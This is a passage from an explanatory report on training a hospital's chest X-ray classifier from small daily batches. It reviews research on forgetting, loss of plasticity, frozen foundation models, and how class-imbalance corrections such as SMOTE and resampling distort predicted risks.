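λ lies between 0 and 1. Shrinking the parameters makes the network less confident but mostly preserves which class it ranks first, so the old images produce sizeable gradients again. With λ at 0.6, networks were as accurate as those trained from scratch and trained much faster. This remedy requires retraining on the old images. A hospital that has deleted them would have data from only 20 patients to rebuild the network's confidence.

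Later studies have reproduced the gap but differ on how easily it can be closed. *DASH* (2024) likewise reports that it appears when the added data come from an unchanged population. In *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (2025), penalties that keep parameters small closed the gap in most small networks but gave no advantage in VGG-16, a larger network. Ash and Adams had found that such penalties helped their ResNets but did not remove the gap.

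The more serious challenge comes from *Revisiting Warm-Start Training*, presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, which argues that the earlier experiments often left out standard parts of training, above all data augmentation. Augmentation means training on altered copies of each image, such as cropped or mirrored ones. The paper finds no loss from warm starts when standard training is used, whether the network begins from random parameters or from a pretrained model. Ash and Adams did leave out augmentation, and their ResNets' accuracies of 52% to 78% are well below the 90% or more that such networks normally reach on CIFAR-10. The gap may therefore be real but due mostly to an unusual way of training.

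Augmentation does not solve forgetting. Lee and Storkey used random crops and mirror images throughout, and their networks still lost most of what they had learned about individual batches. Augmentation also needs some care in medicine, since mirroring a chest X-ray puts the heart on the wrong side.

Neither side of this dispute has shown what happens with batches of 20. Ash and Adams used batches 50 times larger, and *Revisiting Warm-Start Training* covers training on large datasets. Ash and Adams think a warm start helps when labelled data are scarce, but their evidence comes from networks first trained on a different dataset. The question is not very pressing for a hospital with a few thousand stored images, because it can train both ways and compare the results. A hospital that must delete its images has to use a warm start, because a fresh start would leave it with a model trained on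 one day's patients.

### Loss of plasticity

A network that has trained for a long time can also become worse at learning anything new. Researchers call this loss of plasticity. Unlike forgetting, it may leave old knowledge intact. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) distinguishes between networks that can no longer fit new training data and networks that fit them but do poorly on new examples. The paper counts Ash and Adams's result as a case of the second form. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) also studies warm starts as a setting in which a network has to overwrite features it learned earlier.

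*FIRE* (2026) lists several warning signs that researchers have found in affected networks. Some units stop responding to any input, parameters grow very large, and the network's internal descriptions of different images become less varied. Linear networks don't have the problem, according to several studies that *FIRE* cites, including Dohare and colleagues' 2024 paper in *Nature*. This is another point in favour of simple models, although a linear model may read X-rays too poorly for this to matter.

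Loss of plasticity probably would not affect the hospital's model in its first year. Five steps a day for 220 days make 1,100 steps, which is a short training run. Most of the research also tests networks on abrupt changes of task, and *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* finds that the loss is less of a problem when the data change gradually. Data from patients with the same diagnoses in the same department change even more slowly. The risk would be greater for a model that stays in use for many years or trains for hundreds of steps on every batch.

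Loss of plasticity would also be hard to recognise. Dohare and colleagues measured how well a network learned each new task as it arrived. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) points out that this measure is accurate only if the tasks are equally difficult, and instead tests whether a network after long training can still improve on new data within a fixed amount of further training. In the hospital, accuracy would stop rising, but this also happens when a network has reached the limit of what it can do, when the labels are unreliable, or when the network forgets as much as it learns from each batch. Any of these four problems could explain the plateau of 60% to 68% that Naim and colleagues saw. Training a new network on all the same patients would help to distinguish between them, but the hospital would need to have kept the images.

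## Starting without a curated training set

A hospital with no archive has to teach its network everything from the daily batches, including the basics of interpreting images. Most developers skip that stage by starting with a network already trained on a large collection, often ImageNet (over a million everyday photographs in 1,000 classes), and continuing to train it on their own medical images.

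### What pretraining supplies

An image classifier has two parts. The backbone, or encoder, turns an image into several hundred to a few thousand numbers called features, which respond to edges, textures and shapes. The head, often a single layer, combines the features into a score for each diagnosis. Nearly all the parameters are in the backbone, and many of its features are useful for any kind of image, so a hospital can reuse a backbone pretrained on other images. If those images were labeled with the same diagnoses the hospital uses, the head also starts with a reasonable boundary between them.

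Pretraining may also make the parameters less easily disturbed. Close to the best parameters for the old data, the loss on those data rises roughly as

increase in loss = ½ × curvature × (distance moved)²

If the curvature is a quarter as large, the same evening's update does a quarter as much damage. *Transfer without Forgetting* (2022) cites evidence that pretraining leads networks to these flatter regions. The weights of a network that already has useful features may also need to move less, and halving the distance they move cuts the damage to a quarter.

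Without pretraining, the first few patients have an unusually large influence on the network. In its first week the hospital X-rays 100 patients, about five of whom have a mass. If one of the five has a pacemaker, that patient supplies a fifth of the evidence about what masses look like. In a curated set of 1,000 X-rays with the same mix, one such patient would supply a fiftieth. If the first day's batch contains no mass, the network starts its second day without having seen one of its three diagnoses.

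### Three experiments with small daily batches

Naim and colleagues tested how much a pretraining set matters when images arrive 20 at a time. Besides the chest X-ray experiment, they ran an easier one with small images from the Medical MNIST collection, in which the network had to tell apart chest X-rays, hand X-rays and head CT scans.

| Task | Pretraining images | Days of 20 images | Total images | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
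|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of scan | 500 | 300 | 6,500 | about 75% | about 95% |
| Type of scan | None | 500 | 10,000 | about 45% | about 95% |
| Chest X-ray diagnosis | 1,000 | 170 | 4,400 | about 60% | 60–68% |
| Chest X-ray diagnosis | None | 220 | 4,400 | about 32% | 60–68% |

On the easy task, the pretrained network reached 95% accuracy with 3,500 fewer images than the network without pretraining. Some of this lead came from extra training steps. Pretraining ran for five epochs, or about 160 steps, while each daily batch got one epoch, or two steps, so pretraining added as many steps as about 80 days of batches. Both networks ended with a loss of about 0.4, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of 67%. A network that is right 95% of the time should give it a higher probability, so neither had finished learning.

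The chest X-ray networks trained on the same number of images, but one was pretrained on its first 1,000 in mixed order before the small batches began. That network then made little progress for 100 days. Its test accuracy mostly varied between 50% and 65%, and on some days it was about ten points lower than at the start. Accuracy peaked at about 69% near day 140. A hospital using this network would have lost little by locking it for the first 100 days.

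The network without pretraining caught up, but its early patients would have faced more classification errors. If its accuracy rose evenly from 32% to 60% over the first 100 days, it misclassified about 1,080 of the first 2,000 X-rays, compared with 800 for a model that stayed at 60%.

A third experiment dealt with a practical problem: how to know when to stop training on a batch. Developers normally watch the accuracy on a validation set, which consists of labelled images kept out of training and used to choose settings such as the number of epochs. A hospital with no archive has to build one from its daily cases. Naim and colleagues gave a network 50 chest X-rays a day for ten days, some upright and some turned to the left or right, and it had to say which. They trained for 150 epochs on each day's training set and compared two ways of forming the validation set:

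| | Training images | Validation images | Validation accuracy of 90% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole days | All 50 from yesterday | All 50 from today | On day 10 |
| Split days | Half of yesterday's and half of today's | The other half of today's | From day 6, with later dips to 80% |

Splitting each day's images gave good results sooner, partly because the other method had nothing to train on during the first day. Validation accuracy fluctuated more with the daily split, over a range of about 30 percentage points compared with 20. Sample size explains most of that difference, because accuracy measured on 25 validation images is about 1.4 times as noisy as accuracy measured on 50.

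In both versions the loss jumped on two of the ten days, which Naim and colleagues interpret as catastrophic forgetting. They may be right, since 150 epochs on 50 images means about 600 steps per batch. But the validation images also changed every day, so a jump could equally mean that the network had overfitted the previous day's images or that the new ones were harder.

### Whether small batches match ordinary training

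Naim and colleagues conclude that their method is on par with ordinary training. For the chest X-rays, their evidence is that other researchers have reported accuracies of about 65% to 75%, but those researchers trained other networks, partly on other tasks. A fair test would train the same network on the same 4,400 images, shuffled together, and Naim and colleagues don't report one. Lee and Storkey made this kind of comparison with photographs and found a gap of 28 percentage points.

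They also report no repeated runs, so the effect of the random image order is unknown. With about 1,260 test images, an accuracy of 65% has a margin of error of about 2.6 points, so the two peaks of 68% and 69% are indistinguishable. Accuracy also swung between 60% and 68% from day to day. Because the test images stayed the same, most of that movement came from changes in the network, and a hospital's final model could be several points better or worse depending on the day training stopped. Peak accuracy also overstates typical performance, because it is the best of about 200 measurements.

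The split between training and test images may also have helped the networks. The experimenters describe shuffling images, not patients, and the public collection contains several X-rays of many patients. If X-rays of the same person were in both sets, a network could have done better on the test images because it had trained on other images of that person's chest.

The equal mix of three diagnoses matters most for the hospital, where 70% of X-rays are normal. A program that called every X-ray there normal would score 70%, higher than either network's peak. The experiment shows that a network can learn three equally common diagnoses from small batches, but provides no evidence about a diagnosis that affects one patient in 20.

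Naim and colleagues also describe the networks "without pretraining" as trained from scratch, but do not state whether the initial parameters were random or came from ImageNet. They adjusted the images' brightness and contrast to ImageNet's averages, but developers often do this in either case. In the scan-type experiment, they trained the network with Adam, which moves each parameter by roughly the learning rate at every step, so 1,000 steps at a rate of one millionth move it by about 0.001 at most. Reaching 95% accuracy with such small changes is easier to explain if the network already had useful features. If it did, the study compared general pretraining alone with general pretraining plus a small local set, and a hospital starting from random parameters should expect slower progress.

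### How far pretraining prevents forgetting

*An Empirical Investigation of the Role of Pre-training in Lifelong Learning* (2021) compared a pretrained language model with a randomly initialized copy on a series of question-classification tasks. Both did about equally well on each task at first, but the pretrained one forgot significantly less. *A Closer Look at Rehearsal-Free Continual Learning* (2022) found that pretraining greatly improved how well several image-classification methods learned new tasks but had little effect on forgetting. The two results are compatible because some of the methods in the second paper already prevented forgetting by restricting how far the parameters could move. Without pretraining, this restriction made those methods poor at learning new tasks. Pretraining provided good features, so the parameters no longer needed to move far.

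A network can forget the general features it learned in pretraining. *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting* (2023) pretrained a network on ImageNet and then trained it on a sequence of very similar photographs, but the features still quickly lost their generality. A hospital that updates the whole network every evening may therefore lose the benefit of pretraining within the first few months.

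Newer and larger models forget less in studies outside medicine. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) found only low to moderate forgetting when developers continued training large language models on specialised text, with slightly less in bigger models. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports similar resistance to forgetting in models that control robots.

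The medical evidence is less encouraging. *Domain-incremental white blood cell classification with privacy-aware continual learning* is closest to the hospital's case, because the diagnoses stayed the same while the source of the images changed. Training on each new source alone significantly reduced accuracy on the first, and joint training gave the highest accuracy. The backbones included a standard ImageNet network and UNI, a foundation model for pathology.

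A model updated on very few cases can lose much of what it learned earlier. In *Few-Shot Continual Learning for 3D Brain MRI with Frozen Foundation Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a pretrained network to outline brain tumours from 32 labelled scans and then to estimate people's ages from another 32. When they updated the whole network, the overlap between its tumour outlines and the correct ones, measured from 0 to 1, fell from 0.80 to 0.16. When they kept the backbone fixed and trained only the output layers, the overlap barely changed, from 0.79 to 0.78, but the age estimates were poor. Outlining tumours and estimating ages differ far more than two days of chest X-rays do, so this is close to a worst case. The exact numbers are also somewhat doubtful, because the researchers entered an age of 50 for everyone whose age was missing, and because storing old examples, which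 normally reduces forgetting, made it worse.

### Using a frozen foundation model

The hospital would send each X-ray through a foundation model whose weights are frozen, or kept fixed, and train only a small head on the resulting features. This frozen backbone cannot forget anything, and the hospital can get good features without a curated set of its own.

Elkhayat, Mahmoud and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation Models as Class-Incremental Learners for Dermatological Image Classification*, tested this approach on three collections of skin images, adding new diagnoses in stages. The smallest collection had 963 images:

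| Training method | Balanced accuracy, smallest collection | Balanced accuracy, largest collection |
|---|---|---|
| Updating a whole network on new diagnoses only | 36.5% | 51.5% |
| Joint training | 68.3% | 82.1% |
| Frozen general model (CLIP) with small heads | 71.2% | 88.4% |
| Frozen skin model (PanDerm) with small heads | 77.8% | 92.3% |

The frozen models beat even joint training, so their features were presumably much better than those of the jointly trained network. CLIP was trained on captioned pictures of all kinds and came fairly close to the specialised model. This suggests a hospital can get much of the benefit without a model made for its own type of image.

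Elkhayat and colleagues report zero forgetting for the frozen models, compared with 51 to 55 percentage points for updating a whole network. The zero is hard to accept. They trained a separate head for each group of diagnoses and chose the diagnosis with the highest probability across all heads. Each head's probabilities must add up to 100%, even when the patient's diagnosis belongs to another head. A newer head can therefore give a wrong diagnosis a higher probability than the correct head gives the right one, so accuracy on old diagnoses can fall even though no old parameter has changed.

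The hospital's model would still forget under this design. Its three diagnoses stay the same, so every evening's update would change the same head, and a fortnight without a mass would push the mass score down. The hospital could instead store the average features of each diagnosis and assign a new patient to the nearest average. It can update an average exactly, one patient at a time, and the result does not depend on how the patients were divided into batches. But with PanDerm, Elkhayat and colleagues' simplest version of this method scored only 58% on the largest skin collection, compared with 92% for trained heads.

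Light tuning is a middle course that keeps the backbone frozen and trains small added modules. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PICE*, use it to add new diagnoses to an ImageNet model. Qazi, Nwadike and colleagues (2025), in *UNICON*, use it to extend a chest CT model to other tasks, though they do not establish how much data each extension needs. A frozen model can also avoid updates altogether by learning from stored examples when it makes a prediction, but *Continual Learning without Continual Training* still needed annotated source images of the same kind as the later ones, which someone has to curate, even if the hospital does not.

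### How many labelled cases a good encoder saves

For the hospital, the most relevant estimates come from Nechaev, Przhezdzetskaia and colleagues (2025), in *How many samples to label for an application given a foundation model?*. They froze four encoders and trained a head to detect each of 21 chest X-ray findings, using between 5 and 1,000 positive cases and five normal X-rays for every positive one. They repeated each experiment ten times and fitted a learning curve to the results:

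AUROC = α − β / n^γ

Here n is the number of positive cases, α is the level at which the curve flattens out, and β and γ describe how far below that level it starts and how quickly it rises. From the results with at most about 50 positive cases, they estimated how many would bring the AUROC to 0.90. For a mass in a lobe of the lung, the encoder made an enormous difference:

| Encoder | Pretraining data | AUROC with all training cases | Estimated masses needed for 0.90 |
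|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet photographs | 0.71 | Over 1 million |
| Rad-DINO | 1.2 million medical images | 0.81 | 156,000 |
| XrayCLIP | A million pairs of images and text | 0.86 | 7,605 |
| XraySigLIP | The same million pairs | 0.96 | 53 |

At one mass a day, the hospital would collect 53 in about 53 days, but with the ImageNet encoder it would in effect never collect enough. The large estimates are extrapolated from a few dozen cases and shouldn't be taken as real patient numbers, but the measured AUROCs also differ widely. The last two encoders had the same pretraining data, so a hospital can't judge an encoder by that data alone. Differences were much smaller in other comparisons. *Benchmarking CXR Foundation Models With Publicly Available MIMIC-CXR and NIH-CXR14 Datasets* (Shin, Marshall and Komorowski, 2025) found one chest X-ray encoder only slightly better than another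 on most tasks.

A model can have an AUROC of 0.90 and still predict unreliable risks. In the sample-size formula from Pate and colleagues, the required number of patients is proportional to the number of parameters. The hospital needed 6,397 patients for a model with 20 measurements, so it would need about 164,000 for one with 512 features, a modest number for an encoder. With the more optimistic assumption about how much the model explains, it would need about 43,000. Methods that strongly shrink the parameters can work with fewer patients.

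### Unknown training data

The figure of 53 masses may also be too optimistic. Nechaev and colleagues tested the encoders on MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest X-rays with radiologists' reports, and took their labels from those reports. XraySigLIP was trained on X-rays paired with text, quite possibly including the same X-rays and reports. A report that describes a mass reveals the label, so the encoder may already have learned some of the test labels. Nechaev and colleagues nevertheless consider the test unbiased, because the encoder never trained on the structured labels themselves.

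In pathology, patients in test sets often also appear in the training data. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks*, traced patient identifiers through public collections of tissue slides. One popular training set included between 83% and 100% of the patients in four test sets. Removing shared patients does not fully solve the problem, because slides from the same hospital also resemble each other in staining and scanning. The audit covered only the later training of these models, because the data used to train their encoders are typically not public.

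When the training data are secret, outsiders can only look for indirect signs that they overlap with the test data. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (Xu, Wu and Ryu, 2026) tested four ways of detecting overlap. Two of them also flagged an older, non-medical model that could hardly have trained on the test questions. A third found close matches for up to 20% of the images in one test set, but when the researchers checked the most suspicious matches by eye, nearly all were similar views of different patients.

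General models carry less of this risk. *CheXGenBench* (2025) notes that researchers must sign an agreement to get MIMIC-CXR, so training data from the open web is unlikely to include it. The hospital has an even better safeguard, because patients who arrive after an encoder's release cannot have been in its training data, so results on them count for more than results on any published benchmark.

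### Findings that the encoder misses

A general encoder can also be a poor fit. In *Enhancing Semantic Segmentation with Continual Self-Supervised Pre-training* (2025), general pretraining raised accuracy from 39.6% to 48.0% on a small collection of skin images but lowered it from 62.5% to 60.7% on chest X-rays for COVID-19.

Medical encoders do worst on the findings for which the hospital has the fewest examples. *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026) compared competing chest X-ray systems and found that performance fell steadily from common findings to those in fewer than one patient in 1,000. A finding's size and contrast also matter. *Big, Bright, or Invisible* (Chevli, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) tested ten frozen encoders on chest CT scans, including 3,001 from a hospital whose data none of the encoders had trained on. All ten handled effusions and medical devices fairly well but struggled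 with small, faint spots. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, detection of solid lung nodules scored 0.26, and detection of two fainter kinds scored 0.05 and 0.02. Among findings in the same organ, higher contrast raised the AUROC by 0.18 on average and larger size by 0.16.

They blame the way these encoders summarise a whole scan in one list of numbers, which a small spot barely changes. X-rays differ from CT scans, but a small mass on an X-ray could be lost in the same way. If the features contain no trace of the mass, more labels would not help the head, and the hospital would have to tune the backbone as well, which makes forgetting possible again. Bayasi, Hamarneh and Garbi also warn in *Continual-Zoo* that tuning a large pretrained model on a small medical dataset can be unstable and damage the general features that made the model useful.

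## Uneven class counts and the predicted risks they distort

A better encoder improves the features the hospital's network works from, but two kinds of imbalance remain. Masses are rare overall, at 5% of patients, so the network has few examples to learn from. Their share also varies from batch to batch, which pushes predicted risks up one evening and down the next. Most published remedies address rarity by giving rare cases extra influence in training. This can help a network recognise masses, but it also inflates their predicted risk, often severely.

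### How one batch changes every patient's risk

The share of each diagnosis in the training data is the class prior. Bayes' rule shows how it enters a patient's predicted risk:

odds of a mass given the X-ray = odds of a mass in the data × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability of having a mass divided by the probability of not having one, so a 5% risk means odds of 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. The likelihood ratio is how many times more common an X-ray like this one is among patients with a mass than among patients without. It depends on what masses look like, not on how many there are. A classifier learns the product of the likelihood ratio and the odds of a mass before seeing the X-ray, so training it on a different mix of patients changes its predictions even if masses look the same.

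Suppose the hospital's model gives all 20 patients in a batch a 5% risk of a mass, and three of them turn out to have one. If the engineer refits only the model's intercept to this batch, the new model has to give them 15%, which is odds of 0.176, about 3.4 times as high. The new intercept then multiplies every later patient's odds by the same number:

| Masses in the batch | Odds multiplied by | Later patient at 5% | Later patient at 20% |
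|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 1 | 5% | 20% |
| 2 | 2.1 | 10% | 35% |
| 3 | 3.4 | 15% | 46% |

A doctor who orders a CT scan when the predicted risk is at least 30% would scan the patient in the last column after a batch with two or three masses, but not after a batch with one or none. The predicted risk changes this much when the model is trained to convergence on a single batch, and less after a few small steps of gradient descent.

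The Monday lung clinic worsens the distortion because the model learns each day's prior one day late. If 17% of Monday's patients have a mass and only 2% of Tuesday's do, a model fully refitted to Monday's share would overstate the odds of a mass for Tuesday's patients about tenfold.

Recency bias is the tendency to predict whatever was common in the latest data. Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Online Continual Learning via Logit Adjusted Softmax*, attribute it to the class prior, by the same reasoning as above. They trained a network on 100 classes of photographs, ten classes at a time. When it trained only on new images, it put every test image into one of the ten latest classes. When stored images of earlier classes were mixed in, it still put about 38% of test images into the latest ten, although only 10% belonged there. The bias should be milder at the hospital, where classes do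 not disappear from new data as they did in this experiment.

### Why overall accuracy hides the loss of a rare diagnosis

Overall accuracy weights each diagnosis by how common it is:

overall accuracy = 0.70 × normal X-rays correct + 0.25 × effusions correct + 0.05 × masses correct

This explains why overall accuracy rose in the earlier example, even though the network lost half of its ability to detect masses after three batches without one. That loss lowered overall accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points, while the gain on normal X-rays alone added 2.1. Balanced accuracy, which gives the three diagnoses equal weight, would have fallen from 73% to 66%.

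The risk cutoff used to make a diagnosis can also make a model look worse than it is. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) reports simulations in which 1% of patients had the condition and the model flagged anyone with a predicted risk above 50%. The median sensitivity was 0% and the median specificity 100%. The probabilities were well calibrated, but hardly any patients have a predicted risk above 50% when the condition is so rare.

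Lowering the threshold solves this without retraining. The same researchers predicted cancer in 3,369 women with ovarian tumours, 20% of which were malignant. At a threshold of 50%, their uncorrected logistic regression had a sensitivity of 31% and a specificity of 96%. At a threshold of 19%, the share of malignant tumours in the training data, sensitivity and specificity were each roughly 70% to 75%. Rebalancing the training data and keeping the 50% threshold gave much the same result.

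A threshold also reflects a clinical judgement. If the hospital orders a CT scan when the predicted risk of a mass is at least 10%, it accepts up to nine unnecessary scans for each mass it finds. That trade-off holds only if about 10% of patients with a predicted risk of 10% have a mass.

### Class weights, resampling and SMOTE

The simplest way to give rare cases more influence is to multiply each patient's loss by a class weight:

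weight = number of patients / (number of diagnoses × number of patients with this diagnosis)

For the hospital's long-run mix, the weights are 0.48 for a normal X-ray, 1.33 for an effusion and 6.67 for a mass, so one mass counts as much as 14 normal X-rays. In a typical batch with one mass, that patient supplies a third of the total weight, so the weighted average over the 20 patients is about as noisy as an unweighted average over seven. The engineer should also calculate the weights from all the patients so far, because weights from a single batch would change with that batch's mix, and a batch with no masses would give no weight for a mass.

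Random undersampling discards patients with common diagnoses until the groups are the same size. A batch with 14 normal X-rays, five effusions and one mass shrinks to three patients. Random oversampling copies patients with rare diagnoses until the groups match, which turns the same batch into 42 training cases, 14 of which are the same X-ray. If that X-ray shows a pacemaker, so do at least a third of the training cases.

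SMOTE (the synthetic minority oversampling technique, from 2002) creates new cases instead of copies:

1. Pick a patient from the rare group, whose measurements are x.
2. Find the five most similar patients in the same group and pick one at random, whose measurements are z.
3. Draw a random number λ between 0 and 1.
4. Add a synthetic patient with measurements x + λ(z − x).
5. Repeat until the groups are the same size.

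If the first patient has a 2 cm mass at age 60, the second has a 4 cm mass at age 70, and λ is 0.25, the synthetic patient has a 2.5 cm mass at age 62.5. Standard SMOTE needs five neighbours, and therefore at least six patients with a mass. Only about one batch in 3,000 has that many, so the hospital could use standard SMOTE only on stored cases. The hospital would also have to interpolate between features rather than pixels, because blending the pixels of two X-rays produces an image of two superimposed chests.

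The evidence for SMOTE is weaker than its popularity suggests. In *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026) counted more than 34,000 works that cite it. In papers that propose a new variant, the variant beats plain SMOTE in 79% of comparisons that have a winner, but independent studies find that the gains from oversampling shrink once researchers use strong models and tune the threshold. From a random sample of 300 applications, Intharah and colleagues estimate that 37% resample the whole dataset before splitting off the test set. Synthetic versions of test patients can then end up in the training data, which inflates the results. The review covers tabular data, so its conclusions apply better to a small classification head on fixed features than to a whole image network.

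### What rebalancing does to predicted risks

Training on equal numbers of patients with and without a mass raises the odds of a mass in the data from 0.053 to 1, a factor of 19. By Bayes' rule, the model's predicted odds should be about 19 times too high, so a patient with a true risk of 5% would get a predicted risk of 50%.

Simulations by van den Goorbergh and colleagues confirm this almost exactly. They trained logistic regressions on 2,500 or 5,000 patients with 3 to 24 predictors and repeated each scenario 2,000 times. They measured the calibration intercept, the amount one must add to every predicted log-odds to make the predictions right on average. Where 10% of patients had the condition, rebalancing should multiply the odds by nine, requiring an intercept of −2.2. The rebalanced models had median intercepts of −2.1 or lower. Where 1% had the condition, the expected intercept was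 −4.6 and the medians were −4.5 or lower. Models trained on the original data had median intercepts between −0.05 and 0.03, and their median AUROC was always at least as high as that of the rebalanced models.

In the ovarian cancer data, the rebalanced models greatly overestimated risk. At risk thresholds of 30% or more, the harm of unnecessary treatment outweighed the benefit of detecting cancers, so treating nobody would have been better than using the models.

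Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, tested the same three resampling methods on ten real clinical datasets with 605,842 patients. The share of patients with the outcome ranged from 1.9% to 34.9% across datasets. They retrained published and new models, including neural networks and ensembles of decision trees, and always resampled to equal numbers of patients with and without the outcome. Resampling did not improve discrimination, as the median change in AUROC was between −0.002 and −0.01. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 or 0), worsened, rising by a median of 0.029 to 0.080. In a hospital where 5% of patients have the outcome, predicting a 5% risk for everyone would score 0.048, and predicting 50% for everyone would score 0.25.

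Of these models, the neural network is the most similar to the hospital's classifier. It was used to predict which of 253,680 survey respondents had diabetes, and 14% of them did. Resampling lowered its AUROC from 0.83 to between 0.80 and 0.82 and raised its Brier score from 0.098 to between 0.160 and 0.183.

The study's comparison on a cardiovascular death dataset is uninformative because something other than resampling had already made the model inaccurate. Trained on the original data, the model had a Brier score of 0.201, whereas giving everyone the average risk would have scored about 0.03. The overall result doesn't depend on this dataset. Andersen and colleagues point out that a milder resampling target, such as one case to four non-cases, might do less damage, and that their findings may not apply to extremely small and imbalanced datasets. Their smallest dataset had 768 patients,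 more than the hospital sees in seven weeks.

In simulations with several machine-learning methods, *The Harms of Class Imbalance Corrections for Machine Learning Based Prediction Models* (Carriero, Luijken and colleagues, 2025) again found that correcting for imbalance led to overestimated risks. Recalibration, which adjusts a finished model's predictions to match observed outcomes, did not always fix this. *Explainable machine learning for predicting in-hospital mortality in acute heart failure* reports the same problem in clinical data. Its heavily corrected models had calibration intercepts between −1.00 and −1.91, which means they overstated the odds of death about three to seven times. The test set included only 13 deaths, so the exact factors are uncertain, but every model overestimated the risk.

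### A more favourable result for SMOTE

In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) found much less damage from SMOTE. Liu tested two kinds of decision-tree ensemble on five public datasets and measured expected calibration error, the average gap between predicted risks and observed frequencies across ten bins of predictions.

| Training method | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 0.052 | 0.850 |
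| Class weights | 0.058 | 0.861 |
| SMOTE | 0.061 | 0.867 |
| Random oversampling | 0.064 | 0.863 |
| Random undersampling | 0.186 | 0.839 |
| SMOTE, then recalibration | 0.021 | 0.848 |

The type of model explains much of the disagreement. In the data from Andersen and colleagues, SMOTE also did fairly little harm to one tree ensemble, raising its Brier score from 0.027 to 0.043, compared with 0.184 under undersampling. But it harmed their logistic regressions and neural network nearly as much as the other methods did. A flexible tree ensemble can perhaps confine the synthetic patients to a small region of the data, whereas a logistic regression has to shift every patient's predicted risk. The hospital's classification head works like a logistic regression, so Liu's reassuring figures probably don't apply to it.

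The same caution applies to class weights. In a logistic regression, giving a mass a weight of 14 produces the same total loss as including it 14 times, so the two methods distort the risks equally. Liu concluded from the small effect of class weights that the harm comes from altering the data rather than from rebalancing the loss, but that can't be right for this kind of model.

Undersampling did the most damage where the condition was rarest. In a dataset with 70 negative cases for every positive one, it raised the calibration error from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu mainly blames the tiny training set of about 50 cases, because another balanced sample of the same size did just as badly. But both samples were balanced, so the comparison can't separate the effect of size from that of a changed prior. One would expect an error of about 0.395 from a model that predicts an average risk of about 41% when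 only 1.4% of cases are positive, which suggests that the changed prior is the cause.

Recalibration more than repaired the damage from SMOTE, but it also removed the gain in AUROC, partly because it used 30% of the training data. Liu did not recalibrate the models trained on the original data, which might have improved just as much, so there is little evidence that SMOTE followed by recalibration is better than recalibration alone.

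### Correcting for a known change in the class prior

If an engineer knows the mix of diagnoses in the training data and the mix among the hospital's patients, a formula can undo the distortion:

corrected odds = predicted odds × (odds among patients / odds in the training data)

Suppose a model trained on equal numbers of patients with and without a mass predicts a 0.8 probability of a mass for a new patient. The predicted odds are 0.8/0.2, or 4. The odds of a mass are 1 in the training data and 0.053 at the hospital, so the corrected odds are 4 × 0.053/1, or 0.21, and the corrected risk is about 17%.

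With three diagnoses, the engineer multiplies each probability by the diagnosis's share among patients, divides by its share in training, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. For a model trained on equal numbers of all three:

| Diagnosis | Predicted | Share among patients | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10% | 70% | 40% |
| Effusion | 30% | 25% | 43% |
| Mass | 60% | 5% | 17% |

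The correction moves mass from the most likely diagnosis to the least likely, although a 17% risk may still justify a CT scan.

The hospital can only estimate its true share of patients with masses. After 1,000 patients, the observed share will usually be between 3.7% and 6.3%, so the corrected risk for a prediction of 0.8 could be anywhere from 13% to 21%. The share also varies by day. Because the lung clinic runs on Mondays, a prediction of 0.8 corresponds to a risk of 45% on Monday and 8% on Tuesday.

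*Calibrating Probability with Undersampling for Unbalanced Classification* (Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and colleagues, 2015) analysed how undersampling biases predicted probabilities. In a related derivation, Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi assume that the chance of keeping a case depends only on its diagnosis. Random undersampling meets this assumption, but SMOTE violates it because its synthetic patients also change what a typical mass looks like. Liu found that the formula failed to repair SMOTE models.

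Differences between patients can also break the assumption. If the lung clinic mostly sees people with large, known tumours, Monday's masses look different from Tuesday's, and correcting the share alone is not enough. Tasche (2025), in *Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers*, studies the general problem and proposes methods based on other assumptions about how the population has changed.

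After months of evening training, nobody knows exactly which prior the network has learned, because recent batches count for more than old ones, by an amount that depends on the number of training steps. The formula therefore lacks a reliable figure for the training odds. The hospital would have to fit a correction to labelled patients instead, which is itself a small update.

### Logit adjustment

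A network can also account for the prior during training. Logit adjustment, named after the logits, or raw scores, behind a classifier's probabilities, adds the logarithm of each diagnosis's share to its score while training:

adjusted score = raw score + τ × ln(share of the diagnosis)

The setting τ controls the strength of the adjustment and is 1 in the simplest version. For the hospital's long-run mix, the additions are −0.36 for normal, −1.39 for effusion and −3.00 for mass. Because these additions already account for how common each diagnosis is, the raw scores only have to reflect the images. When using the model, the engineer can leave out the additions to treat all three diagnoses as equally common, or include those for the hospital's long-run mix to estimate the actual risks.

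Huang and colleagues adapted the method to continual learning by estimating the shares from a sliding window of recent batches, including any stored cases. Their version removed most of the recency bias in the experiment with 100 kinds of photograph and outperformed competing methods on several image collections. They also proved that a classifier that ignores the prior minimises the average error rate across classes, as long as each class keeps looking the same. The proof is about choosing the right class and doesn't guarantee accurate probabilities.

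The window's length matters a lot for the hospital. Suppose a batch has three masses, and the network's raw scores are equal for a patient whose X-ray gives no evidence either way. With a window of only that batch, the adjustment turns the equal scores into a 15% probability of a mass. This matches the share of masses in the batch, so the extra masses don't generally push the mass score up. With a window of 50 batches, the adjusted probability is about 5%, and training raises the score as it would without any adjustment.

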